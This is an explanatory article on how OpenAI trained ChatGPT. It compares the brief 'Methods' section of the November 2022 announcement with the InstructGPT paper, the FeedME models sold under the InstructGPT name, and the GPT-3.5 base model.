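# How ChatGPT was trained: OpenAI's claim that it used InstructGPT's methods with "slight differences"

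## What InstructGPT was and what OpenAI said about ChatGPT in November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. A person types a message, a language model writes a reply, and the conversation can continue for many turns. OpenAI released it to the public, free of charge, on 30 November 2022 and introduced it in a blog post. In the post's twelve-sentence "Methods" section, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the model using "the same methods as InstructGPT, but with slight differences in the data collection setup".

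InstructGPT was an earlier line of OpenAI models, which the company made the default for its paying customers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of the datasets, the training settings, and the test that the people who wrote and judged replies had to pass. No comparable account exists for ChatGPT, so anyone who wants to know how OpenAI trained it has to start from the InstructGPT paper and work out what changed.

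### Why a base model does not simply answer

A language model is a program that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. It can write long passages by adding each predicted token to the text and then predicting the next one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on, to do this on a very large amount of internet text. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. It has not been trained on what people want from it.

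On the internet, the text that follows a request is often not an answer. A question in a quiz or a list of essay titles, for example, is followed by another question. OpenAI's usual example was the prompt (the text a person gives to a model) "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences." The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news story on InstructGPT's release, reproduces GPT-3's response, which was four more prompts asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

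Ouyang and colleagues give similar examples. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments in French. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a few lines of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. They say they chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

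Customers learned to get answers from GPT-3 by writing their requests as documents in which an answer would naturally come next. One sample GPT-3 prompt in the InstructGPT paper introduces a conversation with a helpful and very friendly AI assistant, gives a couple of lines of dialogue, and stops where the assistant is due to speak. The most likely continuation is the assistant's line, so people could already get a rough chatbot out of a base model by writing the start of the conversation themselves.

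### Three steps, one prompt

To address this, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples and judgments from people. The procedure has three steps, and the moon-landing prompt can illustrate all of them. OpenAI published only GPT-3's and InstructGPT's outputs for that prompt, so the steps in between have to be imagined from the procedure.

The method begins with a labeler, someone OpenAI pays to write or rank replies. The labeler reads the prompt and writes a good answer, perhaps two easy sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon, walked around and came home. Ouyang and colleagues call this a demonstration. They collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 further on them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, as in its original training, but the text it predicts is now the labeler's answer. After enough of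 this training, the most likely continuation of a request is a reply to it. The team ran through the data 16 times. By one measure the model had begun to overfit (to fit its training examples at the expense of new ones) after a single pass, but people still preferred the versions with more training.

These demonstrations were short. The median answer was 18 tokens, about one sentence, for prompts written by labelers, and 39 tokens for prompts from customers.

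A model that has gone through SFT will usually attempt the moon-landing question, but it does better on some tries than on others because it picks each token partly at random. The second step uses this variation by having a labeler rank several replies to the same prompt, with ties where two seem about equally good. Of four replies, one might be simple and correct, another correct but full of words no six-year-old knows, a third sidetracked by the phases of the moon, and the last wrong about the story. Labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies gives six pairs to compare and ranking nine gives 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded at least about ten times as many comparisons.

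OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, on those pairs. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, and OpenAI trained it to give the reply the labeler preferred a higher number than the other one. Once it works reasonably well, it can score replies that nobody has read, in place of a labeler.

In the third step, the SFT model writes a new reply to the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. This process is repeated over about 31,000 prompts. Labelers play no part in this step, and the prompts come without demonstrations or rankings. This step is the "reinforcement learning" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the whole procedure.

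Ouyang and colleagues added two restraints. The first was a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because a model trained hard against a fixed scorer can end up writing replies that score well but that people like less. The second was to mix in ordinary text prediction on the kind of data GPT-3 was originally trained on. Plain PPO had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and this mixing reversed most of the decline. They call this variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" refers to it unless they specify otherwise.

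At the far end, InstructGPT's published reply to the moon-landing prompt is one sentence, in which people go to the moon, take pictures and send them back to earth for everybody to see. (The prompt did ask for a few sentences.)

The last two steps can repeat. Labelers rank replies from the newest model, and OpenAI trains a new reward model on those rankings and runs PPO again. For InstructGPT, most of the ranked replies came from SFT models and some from models already trained with PPO.

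All of this took little computing compared with the original training. The largest SFT run took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and the largest PPO-ptx run took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI concluded in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that accompanied InstructGPT's release, that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and teaches it little that is new, which fits the half-successful code question above.

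### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, which let customers' software send text to a model and get text back. It also ran the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models directly. All the customer prompts in the InstructGPT datasets came from the Playground, not from customers' finished products. A notice told Playground users that OpenAI might train on what they typed there. The team dropped near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and removed personal information from the training prompts.

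Customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, since instructions did not work well on it. So OpenAI first had its labelers write prompts of three kinds: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had named when they applied for API access. OpenAI used these prompts to train a first InstructGPT model on demonstrations alone, and put it on the API in early 2021. Customers then started typing instructions into that model, and OpenAI used those prompts in the later datasets.

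The mixture therefore differs a lot from one dataset to the next. These are the training prompts, without the sets that the team held back for checking:

| Dataset | Written by labelers | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings (reward model) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers supplied about 77% of the prompts overall, but only 11% of those with demonstrations. The SFT total also makes the material look more varied than it was, because the team made several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it.

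In the blog post, however, OpenAI says its labelers provided demonstrations "on prompts submitted by our customers to the API", which is true of roughly one demonstration in nine. Similarly, in the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues mention "a small number of labeler-written prompts", although labelers wrote 20% of the prompts in the ranking data and 89% of those in the SFT data. None of this looks like an attempt to mislead, and the full table is in the paper's appendix. But it gives a sense of how loosely OpenAI's short summaries fit the facts in a case where outsiders can check, and the ChatGPT announcement is another short summary, with no appendix to check it against.

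Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the ranking data by type. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Chat was fourth, at 8.4%. The chat prompts were single blocks of text, typically a description of a character followed by a little dialogue, to which the model added one line. The data were more than 96% English.

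### How much better InstructGPT was

In the headline result, labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

A base model is easy to beat in such a comparison, for the reasons above, so the team also tested GPT-3 with an opening text meant to make it follow instructions. Two team members each spent an hour looking for such a text, and the team used the better one. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. In the comparison that got the most attention, they preferred replies from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The Decoder took this to mean that InstructGPT was a 1.3-billion-parameter model,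 but OpenAI trained it in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of judges who had produced no training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors whose preferences had shaped the model. The results did not change significantly when the test used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 instead of prompts written for InstructGPT models.

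On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because the training set had too few prompts with false premises.

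### The announcement's Methods section

Ten months after releasing InstructGPT, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as its "sibling model". In the Methods section of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT but with "slight differences" in how it collected data. Taken literally, this limits the differences to data collection. But it is unclear whether OpenAI meant the procedure in the InstructGPT paper or the somewhat different one it had used for some of the models sold under that name.

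For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI had people write whole conversations in which they "played both sides", the user's and the assistant's. The announcement calls these people AI trainers rather than labelers, the term in the InstructGPT paper. Each demonstration in the InstructGPT data was one reply to one prompt, so a conversation with several turns was a new kind of example. Writing the user's side was less new, since labelers had invented many of the earlier prompts.

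OpenAI also gave the trainers "model-written suggestions" to help them write their replies. Ouyang and colleagues describe no such aid. Depending on how much trainers relied on the suggestions, anywhere from hardly any to a good share of the "human" demonstrations began as model output. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how often trainers accepted the suggestions or which model wrote them.

Then OpenAI mixed the new conversations with "the InstructGPT dataset", which it had converted into dialogue form. There were three InstructGPT datasets, and from the context OpenAI probably meant the one with the demonstrations. Perhaps it used the simplest conversion, which would turn each prompt and its answer into a one-turn conversation. The proportions of the mixture are unknown. The old dataset had 12,725 prompts, so a few hundred new conversations would have been a small share of the mixture,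 and a hundred thousand would have been most of it.

To train a reward model, OpenAI needed comparison data, meaning "two or more" replies that a person has ranked by quality. It took conversations between AI trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. This is the InstructGPT procedure, except perhaps for the number of replies, but the replies answered different kinds of prompts. For InstructGPT, 80% of the ranked replies answered prompts from paying customers with their own purposes, while for ChatGPT, going by this description, they answered messages that trainers wrote as part of their job. This is arguably the largest departure from InstructGPT in the section. OpenAI included it among the slight differences in data collection, which is accurate, though "slight" is a matter of opinion.

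OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in two sentences, writing that it could fine-tune the model by PPO with "these reward models" and that it "performed several iterations of this process". The plural "models" is a little odd, since three sentences earlier the aim was to create "a reward model", and Ouyang and colleagues had used a single one throughout. Each round may have had its own. Several rounds would in any case use the loop more heavily than InstructGPT did, because most of InstructGPT's rankings were of replies from SFT models. In this section, OpenAI doesn't say where the prompts for PPO came from, or mention InstructGPT's penalty for drifting or its mixed-in pretraining text. The phrase "same methods" would cover both of these restraints, if OpenAI meant it that precisely.

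The last three sentences say that OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model "in the GPT‑3.5 series" that had finished training in early 2022, point readers to another page about the series, and say that OpenAI trained both ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. InstructGPT had started from GPT-3, so the starting models differed too, although the same section claimed that the only differences were in data collection. The wording is defensible because a starting model is not strictly a method, but a reader who took "same methods" to include the same starting model would have been wrong.

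Outside its Methods section, the announcement gives some further information about the training in a list of the model's faults. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimization, which the drift penalty is meant to limit. It also wrote that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", and that supervised training can mislead a model because the right answer depends on what the model knows, while the demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. These remarks reveal more about the training than anything else in the announcement, though they describe its results more than its design.

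The announcement directly compares the two models once. Asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT said that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then answered while making clear that it was pretending. Like the sock question, this one has a false premise, but ChatGPT handled it better. A single example proves little, and OpenAI presumably picked it because it came out well. Even if the improvement was general, the announcement gives no way to tell whether it came from the dialogue data, the extra rounds or the newer starting model.

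### No paper followed

OpenAI announced ChatGPT without a research paper and does not appear to have published one on its original training since. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI confirmed that it used RLHF to train GPT-4, the successor model released in March 2023, but declined to give further details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

Outside reviews are consistent with this. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) graded instruction-following models on how open their makers had been, with human-feedback data as a separate item. They treated ChatGPT as the proprietary product that open projects were responding to, and found that few of those projects shared their instruction data either. Two years later, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) still listed ChatGPT's training datasets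 and fine-tuning protocols as undisclosed. The reviewers could have missed a disclosure in an interview or a talk, but they would probably have noticed a full paper.

People have since filled in details that OpenAI left out, sometimes without noticing. *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (2023) correctly observes that OpenAI gave no figure for the amount of training data, and also describes the training as drawing on "a large dataset of human-human and human-chatbot conversations". The human-chatbot part matches the conversations OpenAI used to collect its rankings. But OpenAI mentioned no conversations between two humans, only trainers who wrote both sides, and it did not say whether the dataset was large.

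OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT is still online. According to a bibliographic record, an earlier version was titled *ChatGPT: Optimizing language models for dialogue*. The current page no longer shows the publication date, but other sources give it, including *GPT-Sentinel* (2023), a paper on detecting text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI has added a note at the top saying that the post introduced ChatGPT in 2022 and that the product "has evolved substantially since then". The Methods section therefore describes the model of November 2022 and does not establish how later versions of ChatGPT were trained. OpenAI describes the development of its present models on a help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which includes "human trainers" among the sources of information used and divides development into broad stages such as pre-training and post-training.

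In the table, the InstructGPT column comes from Ouyang and colleagues, and the ChatGPT columns come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Part of the training | Documented for InstructGPT | Stated for ChatGPT | Not stated for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | A model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022 | Which model in the series; its size |
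| Demonstrations and SFT | 12,725 prompts, 89% of them by labelers; 16 passes over the data; learning rates and batch sizes | Conversations with both sides by trainers, who had model-written suggestions; mixed with the InstructGPT dataset in dialogue form | Number and length of conversations; proportions of the mixture; source and use of the suggestions; all training settings |
| People | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI; the screening test; excerpts from their instructions | "AI trainers" | How many; who employed them, and where; how OpenAI chose and instructed them |
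| Comparison data | 33,207 prompts, 80% from customers; four to nine replies per ranking | Random model messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, with several alternatives for trainers to rank | Number of conversations and rankings; replies per ranking; how often trainers agreed |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters, for all sizes of InstructGPT | More than one, going by the plural | How many; their size; all training settings |
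| Reinforcement learning | PPO on 31,144 customer prompts, with a drift penalty and pretraining text mixed in | PPO | Number and source of prompts; whether either restraint applied; all training settings |
| Rounds | Rankings mostly on replies from SFT models, some on replies from PPO models | "Several iterations" | How many; how much new data each one added |

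## Which models the name InstructGPT covered, and what ChatGPT was built on

By the time OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with "the same methods as InstructGPT", it had used the name InstructGPT for at least five models or groups of models. They did not all start from the same base model, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on only some of them. The meaning of the claim therefore depends on which InstructGPT OpenAI was referring to.

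In the announcement, the word "InstructGPT" links to OpenAI's blog post of 27 January 2022, not to the research paper. In that post, OpenAI wrote about two sets of models that it had trained differently, and it mentioned the difference only in a footnote.

### The footnote in the January 2022 post

In the body of the post, OpenAI summarized the InstructGPT paper and then announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API. A reader who saw only the body would conclude that customers were getting the models from the paper.

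In footnote B to the sentence about the API, OpenAI wrote that the API models were "updated versions trained using the same human feedback data". It said they used "a similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe "in a forthcoming publication".

That publication cannot have been the InstructGPT paper. Axios reported on the day of the post that the paper was already on OpenAI's site, and the paper covers the models that the footnote contrasts with those on the API. (The usual date for the paper, 4 March 2022, is that of a later preprint.) No other publication on the method seems to have followed. The closest is the "model index for researchers", a documentation page that OpenAI put online in late 2022, which has a name for the method, one table row and a sentence or two of explanation.

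### FeedME

OpenAI used the name FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

Of the four imagined replies to the moon-landing prompt, suppose the simple, correct one gets a 7 from a labeler. It goes into the training data with the human demonstrations, and the other three stay out, whether they scored a 6 or a 1. OpenAI then trains the model to imitate this data. FeedME uses no reward model or PPO, so it omits most of the paper's second step and all of its third. It still uses people's judgments of model output, which the paper's SFT step does not.

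With FeedME, the model trains only on replies that a person has read and approved. Nothing trains it away from bad replies, whereas in RLHF low scores from the reward model do this. Some researchers would call FeedME a crude kind of reinforcement learning, because people rate the model's own outputs and the best ones are used to train the next version. Others find that use of the term confusing. OpenAI classified FeedME as supervised fine-tuning.

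It is also unclear how much RLHF influenced the FeedME models indirectly. In the index, OpenAI wrote that it trained them on the best completions (replies) from all of its models. Asked where the top-rated samples came from, Jan Leike said they were a mix from previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were trained with RLHF, a FeedME model would have picked up some of the effects of RLHF by imitation.

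### The models OpenAI sold under the name

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and davinci was the full-size model. Most later model names build on these. In the index, OpenAI sorted its InstructGPT models into three training methods: demonstrations alone, FeedME, and PPO. The following list includes those models and the paper's own.

| Model | Started from | Further training | Available to customers |
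|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's InstructGPT, in three sizes | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then PPO-ptx | No close match on the API |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | From early 2021 |
| text-davinci-001, and smaller curie and babbage versions | GPT-3 | FeedME | Default from January 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model | FeedME | During 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | A GPT-3.5 model | PPO with a reward model | From late November 2022 |

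OpenAI's index had a table that matched the models in its research papers with the closest models customers could use. For the paper's InstructGPT, OpenAI entered "No close matching model on API" at all three sizes. Only the 175-billion-parameter version trained on demonstrations alone had a match, davinci-instruct-beta. So the model that beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons was not on sale when OpenAI compiled the table. OpenAI also warned that even the listed matches could differ in small ways that would prevent exact replication of a paper.

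For most of 2022, a customer who used "InstructGPT" through the default settings was using a FeedME model. OpenAI also used the name when it compared ChatGPT's answer to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015 with an earlier model's answer, which treated the visit as real. It labelled the earlier model only "InstructGPT", which by then could have meant any of several models, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which one it was.

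Footnote B probably does not cover every FeedME model either. OpenAI wrote it in January 2022 about the models then on the API, all of which came from GPT-3, and released text-davinci-002 later. According to the index, OpenAI used FeedME for that model too, but the footnote's statement about "the same human feedback data" may not apply to it. OpenAI explained in the index that it generally used the best datasets it had at the time of training, so two models trained with the same method might have different data.

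### How the misreading spread

Reporters accepted the post's account. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* described the demonstrations, the comparisons and the reward model, and reported that OpenAI was making the new models the default on its API. It quoted Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI, who called InstructGPT one of the first uses of RLHF in "an actual consumer-facing thing". Axios also described the paper's model and then wrote that it was now the API's default. Neither report mentioned that the deployed models were trained with a different method from the paper's model. According to VentureBeat, about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT before it became the default.

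MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) still used the simplified version. Its timeline of the technology behind ChatGPT has a single entry for InstructGPT, which it describes as a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. That description is accurate for the models in the InstructGPT paper.

The mistake mattered to researchers because they were using the models on the API as evidence of what RLHF does. In the autumn of 2022, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. The main example was mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly produces the same few outputs where a base model would give varied ones. The post's title attributed this to RLHF, but in November the writer retracted the attribution after hearing from several credible sources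 that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The observations could still stand, but the training method behind them was now unknown.

The writer could not remember how the idea had become an assumption. For months, the writer had discussed these behaviours with dozens of people as effects of RLHF, and no one had objected. The writer thought that perhaps they had taken silence from people who seemed likely to know as confirmation. Footnote B turned up only after the tip, in a search for what OpenAI had published on the matter.

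After the methods became known, a reader proposed comparing davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to see how fine-tuning and RLHF each affect a model's outputs. Another reader doubted this would work because outsiders did not know what data any of the models had been trained on. Also, davinci is GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 started from a GPT-3.5 model, so a difference between them could come from the newer base model, from FeedME or from both. The better baseline for text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002.

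### When OpenAI set out the methods

The model index is hard to date precisely, but the end of November 2022 fits better than October, the date one participant gave in a later argument. When the LessWrong writer published the November retraction, the writer knew of nothing from OpenAI on the subject except the footnote. A reader then replied that OpenAI had just released a description of its models. That description included text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT.

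Press coverage of the name "GPT-3.5" supports the same conclusion. The name became public through the index, and reporters were still treating it as news in December. For example, *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5* calls GPT-3.5 previously unannounced and dates its debut to the Wednesday of ChatGPT's release. On 6 December, AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) also described it as an update that OpenAI had not announced before. It is still possible that an October version of the index existed and few people noticed it.

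OpenAI kept updating the index for some months, adding gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a chat model whose name ends in its date, 1 March 2023. A June 2023 copy of OpenAI's models page, *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), still links to the index for researchers who wanted to know "the differences between model series like InstructGPT and GPT-3.5". OpenAI later took the index down. Archived copies exist, and other people's notes reproduce parts of it. For example, the wiki page *GPT-3.5* includes the old web address and the definition of the series.

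Until the index appeared, customers could not have known that text-davinci-002 was no longer a GPT-3 model. Some publications kept using the old label for a while afterwards. AIwire still called text-davinci-002 a GPT-3 model in the same article that introduced the GPT-3.5 series, and The Decoder called text-davinci-003 both GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's latest GPT-3 model in the headline of its report *GPT-3.5*.

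### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

The matter came up again on LessWrong in 2025. One commenter had believed that OpenAI was generally truthful about its research, whatever its conduct in business, but now considered this a definitive case of lying. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the paper's InstructGPT. This commenter said it was easy to get the wrong idea without reading the documentation very carefully, and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion, although some of its researchers had. The commenter was then challenged to name one person who had read the documentation correctly between the January post and the index. By this point the charge was that OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022.

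The documents do not support the charge of lying. On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed in a footnote on the same page that the models on its API had a different training method. A company trying to hide the difference would be unlikely to have written that footnote, and the index that followed clearly listed which model had which training.

These facts support the charge that the post was misleading. OpenAI used "these InstructGPT models" for both the models that had won the comparisons and the models it was selling, as if they were the same. It called RLHF the "core technique" for training InstructGPT, which by its own later classification was untrue of every InstructGPT model that customers were using by default. OpenAI did not release the publication it had promised. "Slightly different" is a generous description of a method without a reward model or any reinforcement learning. The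 challenge to find one careful reader is a good test of how misleading the post was, and the coverage in VentureBeat and Axios suggests that few people would have passed it. The test gives no evidence about whether OpenAI intended to mislead readers, and neither does any public document.

Another commenter traced the confusion to the paper, where Ouyang and colleagues used the name InstructGPT for models trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later listed FeedME models under the same name. The most likely explanation for most of the confusion seems to be that a name from a research project became the name of a product line, and the two then developed separately.

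The episode is mainly a reason to be careful with the word "slight" in OpenAI's description of ChatGPT. OpenAI had described a method without reinforcement learning as slightly different, and ten months later it used "slight differences" for whatever separated ChatGPT from InstructGPT. Unless the ChatGPT announcement is false, though, ChatGPT's training did include reinforcement learning, because OpenAI explicitly named PPO and reward models there.

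### The GPT-3.5 model under ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT was built on a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI defined the GPT-3.5 series as models trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI listed three models in the series: code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

text-davinci-003 is a poor candidate. It was the newest of the three, and OpenAI had only just released it. For ChatGPT to be built on it, OpenAI would have had to finish it in early 2022, when the underlying base model had only just finished training. AIwire nevertheless reported, without giving a source, that "ChatGPT is based on text-davinci-003". The reporter probably saw the newest model at the bottom of OpenAI's list and assumed that ChatGPT came next.

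Between the other two, the evidence favours code-davinci-002, which OpenAI described as a base model. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said his team built its chat assistant on top of GPT-3.5, which "was done training at the beginning of 2022" and was good at both language and code. That sounds like a base model. The announcement also says that OpenAI mixed the old InstructGPT data into ChatGPT's supervised training, which would have been a less obvious choice if it had started from text-davinci-002, which already had instruction training. Neither point is conclusive, and OpenAI may have used a closely related model that it never released.

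Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist who worked on ChatGPT, gave a simpler account in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published about three months after the release. He said ChatGPT "is fine-tuned from the same language model as InstructGPT", using a similar method with some added conversational data and a slightly adjusted training process.

If InstructGPT means the models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, the statement is wrong, because GPT-3 came out about two years before the GPT-3.5 model was ready and was trained on a different mixture of data. If it means text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003, the statement is true or close to it, because both belong to the GPT-3.5 series and OpenAI listed both as InstructGPT models. Fedus presumably meant these, since they were the InstructGPT models in use while he was working on ChatGPT.

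Just before the quotation, the magazine describes InstructGPT as an earlier fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in January 2022. But the January models came from GPT-3, as OpenAI wrote in its post and the same magazine had reported a month earlier. The magazine seems to have combined the release date of one InstructGPT with the starting model of another.

Of the models called InstructGPT, the paper's models and text-davinci-003 were trained with PPO, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 started from GPT-3.5. Only text-davinci-003 shares both its training method and its family of starting models with ChatGPT. It would be an odd model for the announcement to refer to, though, because OpenAI had only just released it and the announcement links to a post from ten months earlier. More likely, "InstructGPT" meant the general recipe in the announcement, and Fedus used it for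 the current product line.

Others at OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a new version of something customers already had. Leike told the magazine that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. Schulman thought the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, and that ChatGPT was mainly more accessible and usable.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, recalled that the team preparing the release did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 had already been "out there in the world". In testing, the team found some unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. This argument works only if ChatGPT shares its starting model with the products already on sale. It would have been much weaker under the other meaning of InstructGPT, which refers to models built on GPT-3.

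### Outsiders' family trees

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, outside researchers were trying to work out which models it came from. The best-known attempt is by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), who started writing on 8 December, published three days later and kept revising the text until May 2023. They wanted to trace the abilities of the GPT-3.5 models to their sources, partly to help people reproduce the models. They relied on OpenAI's public documents and the models' behaviour, and had no access to OpenAI's records.

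*How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* correctly treated supervised instruction tuning and RLHF as different things, as *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* records. Most press coverage had missed this important distinction, and later accounts of the post sometimes blurred it. Yang's *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, a set of University of Chicago slides that draws mostly on the post, correctly groups text-davinci-001 with models that learned to follow instructions from supervised training. But its outline then gives "GPT-3.5" as the example of RLHF, which is true of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT but false of text-davinci-002.

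OpenAI's wording makes it hard to tell which models were developed from which. In its index, OpenAI describes text-davinci-002 as "based on" code-davinci-002, meaning it was developed from that model. But it calls text-davinci-003 "an improvement on" text-davinci-002, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 an improvement on text-davinci-003, "optimized for chat". An improvement could be the older model with more training or a separately trained replacement.

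Many readers took it to mean that text-davinci-003 was trained from text-davinci-002. *GPT is something really wide*, an online guide to the models, is typical in describing text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with PPO training added. This may be correct. OpenAI confirmed the PPO training, and in the paper's procedure PPO follows supervised fine-tuning, so the supervised stage could well have been FeedME. But OpenAI could also have started again from the base model with newer data, and the index does not show which it did.

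The evidence is better for ChatGPT, and it goes against the single line of descent from text-davinci-003 that the index would suggest if read as ancestry. Schulman described two parallel efforts. Instruction following was the main one because OpenAI was selling those models. The chat assistant grew out of an earlier project on answering questions with the help of web browsing, and his team worked on it for most of 2022. He called it an "alternative branch" that people forgot about for a while after GPT-4 finished training in August and the instruction-tuned versions of that model drew everyone's attention. The two efforts came together when OpenAI mixed their datasets.

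Schulman also mentioned another instruction-following model, trained with RL and released "a little before ChatGPT", which must be text-davinci-003. He thought it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT if it had been given a chat interface, though it was good at writing and poetry and worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. His description makes it a sibling of ChatGPT from the other branch, and OpenAI's announcement also called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT. He and his colleagues had been testing early versions of the chat model with outside users for a few months before ChatGPT's release, so the chat model was well along when text-davinci-003 came out.

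The line in the index also describes a later model. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first three months, so gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 was not quite the ChatGPT of November 2022. "Improvement" there is probably best read in a commercial sense, since customers who had been using text-davinci-003 could now get a model better suited to chat at a tenth of the price.

In its 2023 documentation, OpenAI listed training data up to June 2021 for text-davinci-003 and up to September 2021 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which complicates even the two-branch picture. The later date might come from newer material in the fine-tuning. Or the chat models may have started from a slightly different base model in the same series, in which case Fedus's "same language model" would be an approximation even for the models on the API.

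## The conversations that trainers wrote

OpenAI first trained a GPT-3.5 model on a mixture of old InstructGPT demonstrations and new conversations in which one trainer wrote both sides. It counted these conversations among the "slight differences" from InstructGPT, though they came from a separate research project.

### An old example and a new one

OpenAI's announcement included none of the trainers' conversations, so any example has to be invented. One can be based on the moon-landing prompt from the InstructGPT release. In the older data, that prompt would be a single request for an explanation a six-year-old can follow, paired with a labeler's short answer.

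To turn a request and its answer into a dialogue, one only has to label the request as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The wording stays the same, and the conversation ends after the answer. The model learns from these labels to write as the assistant when its turn comes.

OpenAI would have had to decide how to convert other old examples. Labelers wrote some prompts as an instruction with several worked examples, such as three film reviews marked positive or negative and a fourth for the model to mark. OpenAI could have put all of that into one long user message, or turned each review and its mark into a separate exchange. Prompts that already contained dialogue are harder to convert. A model trained on such a prompt as a single message learns to write the next line of a script at a user's request, while a model trained on it as separate messages learns to be the character.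 OpenAI wrote only that it had "transformed" the dataset into a dialogue format.

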